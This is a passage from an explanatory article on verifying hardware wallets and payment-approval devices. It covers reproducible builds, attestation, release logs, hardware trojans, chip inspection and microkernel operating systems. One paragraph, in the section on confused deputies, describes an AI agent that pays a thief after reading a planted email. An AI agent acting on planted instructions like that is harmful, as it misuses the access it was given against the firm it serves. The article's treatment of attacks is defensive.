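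Another remedy is to avoid relying on an existing compiler. *Trusting trust*, by the European defense technology company Helsing, describes starting from a 256-byte program, small enough for a person to check byte by byte. That program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds a better one, and so on up to a full set of modern tools. People can read the source code for each stage, so they don't have to trust a large compiler that nobody can read in its compiled form. But they still have to read all of that source code, and the whole process runs on a processor they can't check in the same way.

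Each version of the Go compiler can be built with an earlier one, back to version 1.4, which was written in C. The compiler never has to compile itself, so a hidden addition cannot persist in Go alone, but the C compiler used to build version 1.4 could still insert one.

### From the download to the device

The bookkeeper's firm may now know that the file on the maker's website came from trustworthy source code and a trustworthy compiler, but it doesn't yet know that her device runs that file. *Reproducible builds in hardware wallets* (Kamila, 2026), on the blog of the wallet maker Keycard, describes a procedure that compares an outsider's build with the program the maker ships. The procedure doesn't check the device, so the post goes too far when it calls reproducible builds the only way to verify "that the firmware running on your device" matches the published code. WalletScrutiny is more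 careful. It warns that a user might receive a different program with the same version number, and that it is even harder to make general statements about the hardware wallet in someone's hands.

Even if the bookkeeper installs the checked file herself, the software on her laptop might send the device something else. *10 Rules for the Secure Use of Cryptocurrency Hardware Wallets* (2018), by the security firm Trail of Bits, tells owners to plan for a backdoor in that software. On most devices, however, the bootloader rejects firmware without the maker's signature, so malware on the laptop can't install its own program. The maker could still sign a second, malicious program, or the bootloader could do something other than install the file it receives. Owners who can load their own signing key, as on the Passport Core, avoid the first risk but still depend on the bootloader and the chip.

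The owner can sometimes read the program back out of the device and hash it, but makers usually disable the connection that allows this because a thief could also use it to read out secrets. The hash is also unreliable if the device's own software handles the read request, because a malicious program can keep a copy of the genuine one and send that instead.

Attestation tries to prove which firmware a device is running, using a key that malware and counterfeiters don't have. In a typical design, the factory creates a private key inside the device, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the device starts, a small permanent program in the chip hashes the firmware before running it and stores the result where the firmware can't alter it. To check the device, a computer sends it a fresh random number. The device signs that number together with the stored hash, and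 the computer verifies the signature and the certificate. The random number prevents an impostor from replaying an old answer. If outsiders have reproduced the firmware from the published code, the computer can compare the reported hash with theirs.

This works well against somebody who replaces the firmware or builds a counterfeit without a genuine key, but badly against the maker, because the evidence comes from the device under suspicion. The permanent program and the processor compute the hash, and if either is malicious, it can report the hash of the published firmware while the device runs something else. Huang points out that tampered hardware can forge the result of any hash computation. Asking the permanent program for its own hash doesn't help, because that result can be forged too. The owner has to trust some component that nothing else in the device checks, called its root of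 trust. The maker also controls the certificates and could issue one to a device that reports false hashes.

Attestation also covers only what the device hashes, so a genuine Ledger with a hidden screen-reading implant could pass. Attestation stops being reliable if someone extracts a device's attestation key, because a fake could then give the same answers.

### Logs of released programs

If a government ordered a maker to attack one customer, such as the bookkeeper, the maker could publish safe firmware for everyone else and sign a malicious version for that customer alone. Outsiders who rebuild the public version would find nothing wrong. Such targeting is plausible because, as WalletScrutiny notes, Google's app store lets developers send different versions of an app to different countries, device brands and even individual users.

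A public log can make it harder for the maker to hide a malicious version signed for one customer. The maker adds the hash of every released program to a list that anyone can read and that should only grow, and devices reject any program whose hash is not on the list. The maker can still sign a malicious version, but has to leave a public record of it.

The device can check that a program is on the list without downloading the whole list. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which the operator signs. To prove that a program is on the list, the operator supplies the neighboring hash at each level, and the device recomputes the final hash and compares it with the signed one. For a list of a million programs, the proof takes about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a newer list contains everything in an older one,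 so the operator can't quietly delete an entry.

A dishonest operator could still show the bookkeeper one list and everyone else another. To prevent this, independent witnesses can sign the final hash after checking that the list has only grown, and the device can require several of their signatures. Even then, a log exposes a malicious program only if someone notices the unexpected entry and investigates. Levsen lists logs for comparing the results of independent rebuilders as future work for Debian.

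Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, combines a log with attestation on a large scale. In the design Apple presented in 2024, the company publishes the compiled software for every production server and records its hash in a public log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running software on the log can read it. Apple also released tools that let researchers run the server software on a Mac. It published the source code of some security-critical parts, but most of the source code remains closed.

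Researchers who examine this software have to work from machine code, which is slow and makes mistakes easier to miss. But they don't need a reproducible build to know they have the right program, because they are examining the released program itself. An open-source wallet without a log has code that is far easier to read, but its owner has less assurance that she received the same program as everyone else. A maker could offer both open source code and a log.

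Apple's design still requires users to trust Apple. The company designs the server chips that produce the attestations, and the phone that checks them runs Apple's mostly closed software. An outsider would find it hard to rule out a special phone update that skipped the check.

An approval device also needs something to check its attestation. The payment service would be a better choice than the bookkeeper's laptop, where malware could display a false "verified" message. The service could require a fresh attestation with each approval, look up the reported hash in a public log and refuse to pay if the hash was missing. A thief who controlled the laptop could not fake that result, but a maker who had built the chip to report a false hash still could.

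## Checking that the chip matches its published design

Neither reproducible builds nor attestation can protect the bookkeeper if her device's chip reports false hashes. A maker can publish the chip's design so that experts can look for circuitry that would do this. But the chip itself is a sealed piece of silicon smaller than a fingernail, and comparing it with the design is far harder than comparing two files.

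### From source code to a sealed package

A digital chip begins as RTL, which engineers write much as programmers write software. They often add finished blocks from other companies, such as a USB controller. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a list of logic gates and their connections, choosing each gate from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. Another program decides where each cell goes and how the wires run. It produces the layout, a file that gives the outline of every shape on every layer of the chip.

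Most chip design companies have no factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. The foundry makes masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the layout onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer. The transistors lie at the bottom, with several layers of metal wiring above them. Workers then test the chips, cut the disc apart, package each chip and ship it to the company that builds the device.

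Different people control the steps in a typical chip's development, as a diagram in *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) shows. Any of these people could alter the chip.

| Step | Result | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | RTL | The design company's engineers and the suppliers of bought-in blocks |
| Synthesis and layout | Layout file | The engineers or contractors who do this work, and the suppliers of their software |
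| Delivery to the foundry | Layout file at the foundry | Anyone who intercepts the file or breaks into the foundry's storage |
| Masks and fabrication | Finished silicon | Foundry employees, or the foundry as a whole |
| Packaging | Packaged chip | The packaging company, which could also put in a different chip |
| Assembly and shipping | Finished device | Chip brokers, assembly workers, couriers, customs officials and warehouse staff |

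One dishonest person may be enough to make chips differ from their published design. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that someone with access to the layout file could swap one standard cell for another, and the foundry's normal production would carry the change into every chip. A customer can also buy a finished device, tamper with it and return it to the shop for resale.

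People do substitute fake chips for real ones. In 2010 US prosecutors charged the broker VisionTech with selling fakes, many of them destined for train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control. Such fraud is different from sabotage, however. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) recounted the case and noted that nobody had yet reported a deliberately sabotaged chip outside research.

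### Why a chip has no hash

In 2019 Huang argued on bunniestudios that "open hardware is precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning that he had no inherent reason to trust either. He held this view even though he had helped design the Novena, an open-source laptop that the press had presented as more trustworthy. Building it had taught him how many closed parts any modern computer needs just to start. He had also edited masks himself while working in the chip business, so he knew that people can still change a chip after its design is final.

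Huang's argument starts with software, where hashes let people rely on an expert's reading of a program. The owner's computer can hash the program immediately before running it, which leaves an attacker almost no time to swap it after the check. A chip can't be hashed, and to see its transistors a laboratory normally has to strip it down layer by layer, which destroys it. The owner therefore never uses a chip that was checked this way. One kind of X-ray imaging leaves the chip intact, but it needs a machine the size of a building, and an owner who sends a chip there has to trust everyone who handles it on the way back. Huang concludes that owners can learn little about the chip in their hands even from a complete published set of masks.

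This is convincing about tampering after the design is finished, but "precisely as trustworthy" is too strong, because the design itself can contain mistakes or backdoors. Huang grants that open hardware can be more correct and transparent in what its designers intended. For example, a reader of the published RTL for his later chip, the Baochip-1x, commented on bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* that the circuit for AES, a standard cipher, seemed to use an outdated protection against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. Huang replied that he had neither written nor reviewed that circuit and could well believe the criticism. Developers who know about the problem can have their software use a different method instead of the circuit. With a closed chip, they would probably have needed laboratory measurements to discover the problem.

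Huang draws three principles from his argument:

1. Keep the hardware simple. People who use a tool to check a chip also have to trust the tool, so ideally the owner, or a friend with some technical skill, can check the device with very little equipment.

2. Check the whole device. A sound processor doesn't help if the keyboard or the display contains a backdoor, so Huang considers open chip projects such as OpenTitan valuable but insufficient.

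3. Let owners check the device and then seal it. They should create the secret keys themselves after the inspection, and the seal should make later tampering obvious, so that they don't have to repeat the inspection whenever the device leaves their sight.

Huang admits that simplicity and whole-device checking conflict with what people expect from electronics. This should be less of a problem for an approval device than for a phone, since the bookkeeper needs little more than a readable screen, a button and a signing key.

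### Two ways to sabotage a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip, made during design or manufacture. Researchers have built trojans to find out how small they can be. Two of their demonstrations show why neither testing a chip nor looking at it is enough by itself.

In 2013, Becker's team first presented a way to alter a chip by changing only its doping. Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to regions of the silicon, and the type of dopant in each region determines how a transistor conducts. An inverter is a simple gate that outputs a 1 when its input is 0 and a 0 when its input is 1. Becker's team showed that the wrong dopants in a few places make an inverter output a 1 whatever its input, without changing the shapes of the transistors and wires.

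They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator holds 256 bits of internal state and encrypts part of it with AES to produce each random number. A trojan can fix most of those bits at values the attacker chose. The output still looks random to everyone else because AES scrambles the state, and the altered design passed its own self-test and a standard set of statistical tests. In slides for Summer School Croatia (2022), team member Christof Paar gave an example with 224 bits fixed and 32 random. That leaves 2³², or about four billion, possible keys, which an attacker can try in seconds. An approval device with such a chip would create a signing key that the attacker could guess, even if its source code had no mistake like the one that made Coldcard owners' keys guessable.

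Becker's team thought that inspection under a microscope would miss a change to the dopant types. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that the dopant types in a specially made chip are visible under an electron microscope, and Paar accepts the correction in his slides. But Yang's team cites an estimate that exposing the layer needed for this inspection costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring.

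A doping trojan is hard to see, but it is always active, so a thorough enough test could detect it. Yang and colleagues designed their trojan, A2, to do nothing until an attacker activates it. They added one small cell to an empty spot in a processor's layout. The cell contains a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a certain wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and between switches it leaks away. Normal programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. An attacker's program switches it many times in quick succession until the capacitor fills, and the circuit then flips the bit that records whether the running program has the operating system's privileges.

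The team had the processor manufactured, then tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. The attack worked on all of them, and five ordinary test programs never triggered it. The attack used far too little power to stand out from the processor's normal fluctuations. To use A2 against an approval device, an attacker would also need to get a program onto it, perhaps disguised as a harmless application. With the operating system's privileges, that program could change the account number on the screen.

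### Comparing a chip with its layout

Yang's team doubted that anyone could find A2 by looking, because its single cell resembles the roughly 100,000 around it. A person would probably miss it, but software can compare every spot on the chip with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on real chips. A red team planted changes, and a blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

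Thorben Moos had designed the four chips during his doctoral research, so the researchers had both the chips and the layouts. CASA's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that they couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts. The blue team looked for mismatches between chip and layout, as it would have done if a foundry had altered the chip. Each layout had ten mismatches. At four, the chip appeared to contain an extra cell where the layout showed only filler, and at the other six, a different cell from the one in the layout.

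To see the cells, the blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. The picture of one chip consists of 4,225 images. Software lined up the picture with the layout, cut out each cell and compared it with another of the same type. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, which engineers name by a size in nanometers (nm). Newer, denser chips have smaller numbers.

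| Chip generation | Cells examined | Planted changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found all 16 extra cells, which suggests that it would also have noticed something like A2, although A2 uses a custom-made cell. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the newest chip. It raised only 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused some of these, and a person can dismiss most of them after a quick look.

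But the red team had picked its changes at random, and a clever attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to count such cells. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each cell type to reduce noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the closest pair on the 65 nm chip had nearly identical patterns. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other, so swapping them inverts a signal inside the chip.

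The team used the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor, to show what this makes possible. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The team did not manufacture these processors, and anyone who tested whether the processor blocks forbidden operations would immediately notice the fault. A trojan that stayed inactive until triggered would need considerably more changes.

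Their method also found all 24 of the original replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed, though it raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip. A sharper microscope would not help much in telling identical pairs apart, but designers can avoid using them. The researchers told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the 28 nm pairs, and the processor's area grew by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. A company that wants others to check its chip therefore has little reason not to exclude these cells.

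All these comparisons need the layout, which the published RTL alone doesn't provide. Someone who ran the RTL through different software, or the same software with different settings, would get the same logic in a different arrangement. For outsiders to make the comparisons, the chip's maker would have to release the layout too, or at least everything needed to regenerate it.

### Looking through the silicon

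Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope reveals nearly everything but destroys the chip. In 2019, Huang guessed that even demonstrating a non-destructive method would cost tens of millions of dollars. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) presents a far cheaper one. Its images are less detailed, but they show the actual chip that the owner will use.

Silicon looks opaque because it absorbs visible light, which has enough energy to free electrons in it. Infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,100 nm has too little energy to do this, so it passes through. Camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they stop responding at about the same wavelength. In a narrow range just below that wavelength, some light gets through the chip and the camera can still detect it. At 1,000 nm, for instance, a chip 0.3 mm thick lets through about a tenth of the light, and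 the sensor has about a tenth of its best sensitivity, so the signal is about a hundredth of its usual strength. A bright lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for the loss.

The user removes the camera's infrared-blocking filter, shines an infrared lamp on the back of the chip and photographs the light that the lowest metal layer reflects. The chip can stay on its circuit board, but its package must leave the back of the silicon exposed, as many packages in phones do. A polished surface gives a much clearer picture.

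The picture can show details down to about a micron, a thousandth of a millimeter. A logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 microns tall, so gates blur together, but memory blocks, processors and other large structures are easy to count. On a 130 nm chip, an older and coarser generation, Huang expects to be able to count the gates. On a 22 nm chip, he can rule out more than a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each) of extra logic, according to bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* (2024).

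For anything smaller, Huang wants to add an electrical test. Most chips contain a scan chain, a path that links their flip-flops so that the factory can load a pattern of bits, run it through the gates and read out the result. On its own, this test could easily be passed by a malicious chip that contains a correct copy of the circuit and uses it only during tests. But the copy would take up space, and an infrared picture would limit how much extra circuitry there could be. Chip makers would have to cooperate, because they usually keep the test patterns secret and disable the scan chain before selling the chip, so that thieves can't use it to read out secrets. Huang suggests letting owners run the test and then disable the chain permanently.

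The combination should work well against trojans that need a lot of circuitry to produce false test results. A2 is harder to detect because it needs no such circuitry. The processor works correctly until the attacker's program runs, and on a 22 nm chip a single extra cell would fall within infrared inspection's margin of error. Doping changes are also invisible in infrared, though a scan test that covered the altered gates might reveal that their outputs never change. Huang describes the combined result as probabilistic and has not yet found a mathematical proof that it excludes every trojan of a given size.

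### Hidden memory in the Baochip-1x

Huang helped design the Baochip-1x with infrared inspection in mind. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunnie studios, May 2026), he uses it to work out what such an inspection can establish about a chip's memory. When a security device starts, its boot program can overwrite the memory with known values to erase any leftover malicious code, but code could survive in hidden memory that the boot program doesn't overwrite. Huang explains that a designer could add several kilobytes that respond only after a program has sent a secret sequence of values, so software that tried every address would not find them. On a chip of this size, the extra memory would not change the outer dimensions, and its power consumption would be too small to distinguish from normal variation between chips.

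Any memory block is easy to see in an infrared picture, because even the smallest is much larger than the finest details the method can show. Huang counted the memory blocks on the Baochip-1x, and the number matched the RTL.

An attacker might instead enlarge one of the existing blocks. One of these blocks holds 1,024 words of 32 bits each, or 4 kilobytes. The bits sit in a grid, and each bit of a word has its own reading circuit at the edge of the grid. These circuits are wide enough to see in the picture, which shows 16 on each side of the block, matching the 32-bit words specified in the RTL. An attacker who made the words longer would have to add more reading circuits.

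Extra rows are harder to spot, since single rows are too thin to see. Each reading circuit serves four bits in a row, so an extra row would add four 32-bit words, or 16 bytes. The row-selection circuits have no addresses left over after 1,024 words, so an attacker who used the foundry's standard memory designs would need a visibly larger selection circuit. Someone at the foundry who could redraw the memory by hand might hide the extra rows better. Huang thinks infrared would probably expose even this on a 22 nm chip, but he can't rule out a change small enough to escape it. He concludes that inspection limits the memory an attacker could hide to a few dozen bytes at most, down from several kilobytes.

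A few dozen bytes can still hold a secret copy of one signing key, which is typically 32 bytes long. But the attacker would also need space for circuits that copy the key, hide the extra rows from tests and release the key later. Huang reasonably considers the attack too expensive to be attractive.

The inspection works only because the RTL is public. Someone looking at a closed chip could count its memory blocks just as easily, but wouldn't know how many there should be. Huang's later work therefore qualifies his 2019 argument. A published design doesn't show that a chip is genuine, but inspectors can use it to learn what a genuine chip should look like.

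### What stays closed, and why

The parts of the Baochip-1x that Huang compares to wires, such as its USB circuitry, are closed for mostly practical reasons. He estimates in bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* that it could be more than a decade before anyone can make a competitive chip using only open tools and components, and he would rather have a mostly open chip now.

Huang also did not design most of the chip. A company called Crossbar was developing a security chip and asked him for advice on making it more open. He agreed on condition that he could put a processor of his choice into some unused space and sell the result under his own brand. Crossbar wanted a proven processor from Arm, whose design is closed. The same chip can therefore be sold as two products, depending on which processor is switched on. This arrangement let Huang produce a chip without raising venture capital, but it complicates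 his claim that outsiders can inspect everything that computes. The claim presumably holds only while the Arm processor is off, and the owner has to trust that the switch keeps it off.

### Precursor's configurable processor

Precursor leaves the factory without a processor, which avoids the problem of a sabotaged one. Its main chip is an FPGA, a large grid of general-purpose logic cells. A configuration file connects the cells into a working processor, and the owner can build that file from published source code.

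Putting the processor on an FPGA makes it much harder to target with a trojan. The A2 trojan depends on a particular wire and a particular bit, and an attacker at the FPGA's factory can't know where either will be. The owner can make targeting harder still by adding a random number to the source, which causes the software to arrange the processor differently. Huang argues on bunniestudios that sabotaging every possible arrangement would take so much extra circuitry that an ordinary X-ray would show a larger chip. The FPGA's configuration is also a file, so people can hash and compare it, much as they do with a reproducible build. Volunteers have worked out enough of the file's format to notice if it switches on an undocumented feature of the FPGA.

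The FPGA remains a closed product of the American company Xilinx, and at the time of Huang's post its configuration software was proprietary too. Some of its circuits, including those that decrypt the configuration file, have a fixed position, so moving the processor around does not protect against a trojan in them. Precursor uses the decryption circuits to seal in the owner's secrets. Researchers had already found a way to extract the key from this family of chips by measuring them during operation, though it took about a day with full access to the hardware. Huang proposed gluing shut the connections that the attack needs.

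The rest of Precursor's design follows from Huang's principles. The Betrusted project planned the device for only a few tasks, such as private messages, login codes and digital currency. The keyboard has only switches and wires, and the owner can take it out and hold it up to a light. The screen is black and white because color screens need a controller chip with millions of hidden transistors. The transistors on this screen are large enough to see through a cheap USB microscope. An approval device would benefit from such a screen, since a malicious display controller could show the supplier's account number even if the processor sent a different one.

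Precursor is expensive because FPGAs are expensive, and FPGAs also use more power than single-purpose chips. Huang developed infrared inspection partly so that he could replace the FPGA with a cheaper chip. The main processor in the Baochip-1x is derived directly from the one in Precursor. A buyer of the cheaper chip relies on an infrared image of it and loses the protection of a processor that the factory couldn't predict.

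### Who can do the checking

The bookkeeper could check Precursor's keyboard herself, but most of the other checks need equipment, skill or the chip maker's help.

| Check | Who could do it | Equipment and cost | Can the owner still use the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a simple keyboard and screen | The owner | A bright light and a USB microscope | Yes |
| Infrared photograph | A hobbyist | A modified camera or USB microscope and an infrared lamp | Yes |
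| Infrared laser microscope | A specialized laboratory | Roughly $1 million for the machine | Yes |
| Scan-chain test | Anyone to whom the maker gives access and test patterns | Little, once the maker cooperates | Yes |
| Electron microscope and layout | A specialized laboratory with the layout | One to two days of imaging per chip, then several hours of analysis; a better microscope costs millions | No |
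| High-resolution X-ray imaging | A handful of physics laboratories | A building-sized X-ray source | Yes, if nobody tampers with it in transit |

Examining chips with an electron microscope is not routine, even for large buyers. Steffen Becker, who worked on the red team and blue team study, told the trade fair COMPAMED that it is worth the expense only if there is already a concrete suspicion. He added that examining a few randomly chosen chips can make it very likely that the rest of a batch is clean.

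Destroying a random sample of chips to examine them is a good defense against a dishonest foundry but a poor one against tampering with a single device. Suppose a bank buys 1,000 approval devices and sends ten, chosen at random, to a laboratory that never misses a trojan. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip has the trojan and the laboratory will find it in the first one it examines. If a dishonest distributor altered 100 of the devices, the laboratory has about a 65% chance of receiving at least one of them. If a courier altered only the device meant for the head of payments, the chance is 1%.

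A non-destructive check would suit that customer better. Huang doesn't expect many people to own an automated machine like his, which photographs a whole chip in minutes. He hopes the few who do will publish reference pictures, and that others will compare their own chips with those pictures, using cheap equipment that takes some patience to use. He also argues that even occasional checks could discourage attackers, who would have to invest in an expensive trojan and then risk its discovery.

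To do this check, the firm with the $4,800 invoice would have to find an acquaintance who owns a modified microscope and is willing to open the device. The acquaintance could rule out a counterfeit chip or a large block of hidden memory if the maker chose a chip with an exposed back and somebody had published a reference picture. To rule out a trojan of one or two cells, the firm would have to rely on a laboratory's report about a different chip.

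## Operating systems small enough to examine

Even if the chip in the bookkeeper's device is genuine and runs the published code, somebody still has to read that code. The operating system largely determines how much they have to read. If every program on the device could access the signing key or draw on the screen, a reviewer would have to read every program.

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure would break its security. Which parts belong to it depends on what the system has to guarantee. The firm with the $4,800 invoice needs a device that signs a payment only after the bookkeeper has seen the account number and pressed "confirm". Any code that could break this rule is part of the trusted computing base, even if its job has nothing to do with payments. The program that runs the vibration motor is not part of it, as long as that program can't affect anything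 else.

In *Why change the kernel ...?*, Heiser (2025) gives the size of a conventional kernel, presumably Linux, as 40 million lines of C. A reviewer who checks 1,000 lines a day, which is fast for security work, would need about 160 years to read that much code, compared with nine working days for 9,000 lines. Any one device uses only a fraction of the 40 million lines, since much of Linux supports hardware the device doesn't have. Huang explained in bunnie studios' *Rust* (2022) that Linux's size and pace of change were among the reasons he and his collaborator Sean Cross wrote their own operating system, Xous, for Precursor.

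### One payment, four services

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges. It can read and change any memory, so all of it belongs to the trusted computing base. A monolithic kernel, such as Linux, includes the file systems, the networking code and the drivers that operate the hardware. If malware on the laptop sends a malformed message that takes over the device's USB driver, the attacker gains the kernel's privileges, and with them control of the signing key and the screen.

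A microkernel does much less. It shares out processor time and memory, keeps programs apart and carries messages between them. Drivers and other services run as separate processes, and a circuit in the processor, the memory management unit, keeps each process out of the others' memory. Foundation's *The Ideal OS For AI Is A Message-Passing Microkernel* (2026) proposes dividing the approval of an agent's action among such processes. One checks the request against the owner's rules, another displays it and a third signs it. With a fourth service to receive data from the laptop, the $4,800 payment would pass through these parts:

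| Part | Its job | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Communication service | Receives the request from the laptop | Block or change the request, but a changed account number would appear on the screen |
| Policy service | Decides whether the request needs the bookkeeper's approval | Let a payment through without asking her |
| Display service | Shows the account number and reports the button press | Show the supplier's number for a payment to the thief, or report a press that never happened |
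| Signing service | Holds the key and signs approved requests | Sign any payment |
| Kernel | Keeps the services apart and delivers their messages | All of the above |

The communication service handles whatever the laptop sends, so it is the easiest to attack. An attacker who takes it over can do little that malware on the laptop couldn't already do, so a reviewer can spend less time on it. The other three services and the kernel still need careful reading, though a good design can reduce the number of parts that do. For example, if the signing service requires a button press for every payment to a new account, an attacker gains nothing from controlling the policy service.

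The communication service must also be unable to change the account number after the bookkeeper has seen it. Betrusted explains that a process in Xous can send a block of memory along with a message and give up ownership of the block. If the communication service hands over the request this way, it can't alter the request afterwards.

### Who may ask for a signature

Separating the services achieves little if any of them can request a signature from the signing service. On most computers, a program can use nearly everything its user can, which security researchers call ambient authority. Foundation objects to it because a program gets the authority in advance and may later use it in ways its owner didn't foresee.

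In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a company's compiler that was allowed to write to a folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save its debugging output and gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it destroyed the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request. An AI agent that pays a thief after reading a planted email is also a confused deputy, because it uses its access to the firm's payment service, which the thief lacks, to do what the thief asked.

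One remedy is the capability, a token that programs can't forge, which identifies a particular thing, such as a file, and gives its holder permission to use it. In Hardy's example, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

Capabilities also reduce the amount of code a reviewer has to read. To find out which programs could misuse the signing key, she reads only those that hold a capability for the signing service or could obtain one. With ambient authority, she would have to read every program that runs with the same user's rights.

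Xous uses something similar. A process receives messages through a "server", which is a mailbox with a 128-bit number, and other processes need that number to reach it. Betrusted's *Xous by Example* describes a build with a kernel, 12 other processes and 27 servers. The logging service has a fixed, public number, while some of the password vault's servers have random numbers that nobody could guess. A name server gives out the numbers that other servers have registered with it, and can restrict access to them. A reviewer therefore has to read the name server's code as well, and check that no program leaks a secret number.

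In Foundation's KeyOS, each application has a signed manifest that lists the messages the application may send. Foundation's programming tools will not build an application that tries to send anything else, but a malicious developer could get around this check. The *API Reference* states that the real protection comes from the application manager, the name server and the kernel, which check each message on the device. A reviewer who has read those three parts can rule out many kinds of misuse by reading an application's manifest instead of its code.

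A manifest doesn't prevent every confused deputy attack. A payment application needs permission to ask for signatures, and it can use that permission to pass on a thief's request. Security then depends on the bookkeeper noticing that the account number on the device's screen is wrong.

### KeyOS and its parent

Foundation built KeyOS from the Xous kernel and a few of its services, which it ported from RISC-V, the processor family used in Precursor, to Arm. It then wrote drivers for every component in Passport Prime and added graphics and applications. Foundation compares KeyOS's relationship to Xous with Ubuntu's relationship to the Linux kernel. The layout given in Foundation's code repository, *KeyOS*, still has the kernel in a folder called "xous".

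Because of this shared ancestry, a mistake found in one system may also be in the other. But processor families differ in how a kernel sets up the memory management unit, so Foundation must have rewritten some of the code that keeps processes apart, and reviews of Xous don't cover those changes. One copy of the KeyOS repository contains only two commits, or recorded sets of changes, while a copy of Betrusted's *Xous Core* contains more than 10,000. Readers can therefore trace how a piece of code in Xous developed, but they may have to compare KeyOS with Xous to find out what Foundation changed.

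Foundation says the KeyOS kernel has roughly 9,000 lines. *Xous* (Cross, 2024) gives 17,000 lines for the kernel that the KeyOS kernel descends from. Foundation doesn't explain how it counted, and the two figures may differ in whether they include comments, tests or code for other processors. Either kernel is short enough for a small team to read, as Foundation claims.

### Outside the kernel

Besides the kernel, the bookkeeper has to trust the name server and application manager, which enforce permissions, and the services that control the screen, check the PIN and perform the cryptography. Foundation gives no line counts for these components. Keylabs' *Passport Prime Security Audit* (2025) quotes lines 993 to 1,042 of one file in the security service, which makes that file alone more than a tenth as long as the kernel. In Xous, the program that manages the screen grew to about 5,000 lines.

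Some drivers also belong on the list, because certain hardware components can write to memory without going through the memory management unit. Unless the chip has another way to restrict them, a malicious driver could use such a component to overwrite the account number or even the kernel. The lights and vibration motor, which have their own services according to Foundation's *KeyOS API Docs*, are much less worrying.

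All these programs also use code from outside the operating system's repository. Xous relies on the standard library of Rust, the language both systems are written in. Huang estimated that the library's code for lists, tables and similar collections came to more than 10,000 lines, much of it very complex. He had once criticized Linux for including such code in its kernel, and conceded that Xous had "just swept a huge pile of code under the rug". He concluded that Xous had failed to meet his goal of a code base one person could fully audit.

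The description of a later talk about Xous, on the events site Calendify, nevertheless says that a technically skilled person can audit the code in a reasonable time. This may be true of the code that Huang and Cross wrote, but an auditor who read only that code would miss much of what runs on the device.

Other code runs only on the developer's computer, when it builds the system. Huang collected the build scripts that came with outside software and found about 5,700 lines that could change files and start other programs. A malicious script could tamper with the finished firmware, much as Thompson's compiler did. Huang admitted that reading the scripts by hand would not expose cleverly disguised malware.

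Finally, the bookkeeper has to trust the boot code, which decides which kernel to accept and could load an altered one. In Passport Prime's recent releases, the boot code is the encrypted part that outsiders couldn't compare with its source.

Keylabs found five minor problems, one in the device's hardware and four in its firmware. Two of the firmware problems were in the code that checks the PIN, one in the bootloader and one in the service for backup cards. None was in the kernel. This doesn't prove that the kernel has no mistakes, but a team that read only its 9,000 lines would have missed all four.

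Keylabs also pointed out a small disadvantage of microkernels. When many separate processes handle secrets, it is hard to predict where copies of them may remain in memory. Keylabs advised Foundation to clear all memory whenever the device starts.

### What Rust prevents

Many serious security flaws are memory errors. A program in C might set aside space for 20 characters of a supplier's name and then copy in 200. The extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can take control of the program. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes and adds checks that stop the program if others occur while it runs.

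Vander Stoep, of Google's Android team, reported that Android's Rust code had a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities as the same amount of its C and C++ code. Google had one near miss, in a section marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers do things the compiler can't check. Operating systems need some unsafe code to control hardware, so a reviewer of KeyOS or Xous should read that code first.

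A program can follow Rust's memory rules and still do the wrong thing, and Rust won't detect the mistake. In Xous, Huang gave each area of the screen a number that showed how far the system should trust its contents. Months later, having forgotten about it, he added a second trust number elsewhere. Some code updated one number and some updated the other. Simple tests still worked, but the screen behaved strangely once dialog boxes and menus began to overlap.

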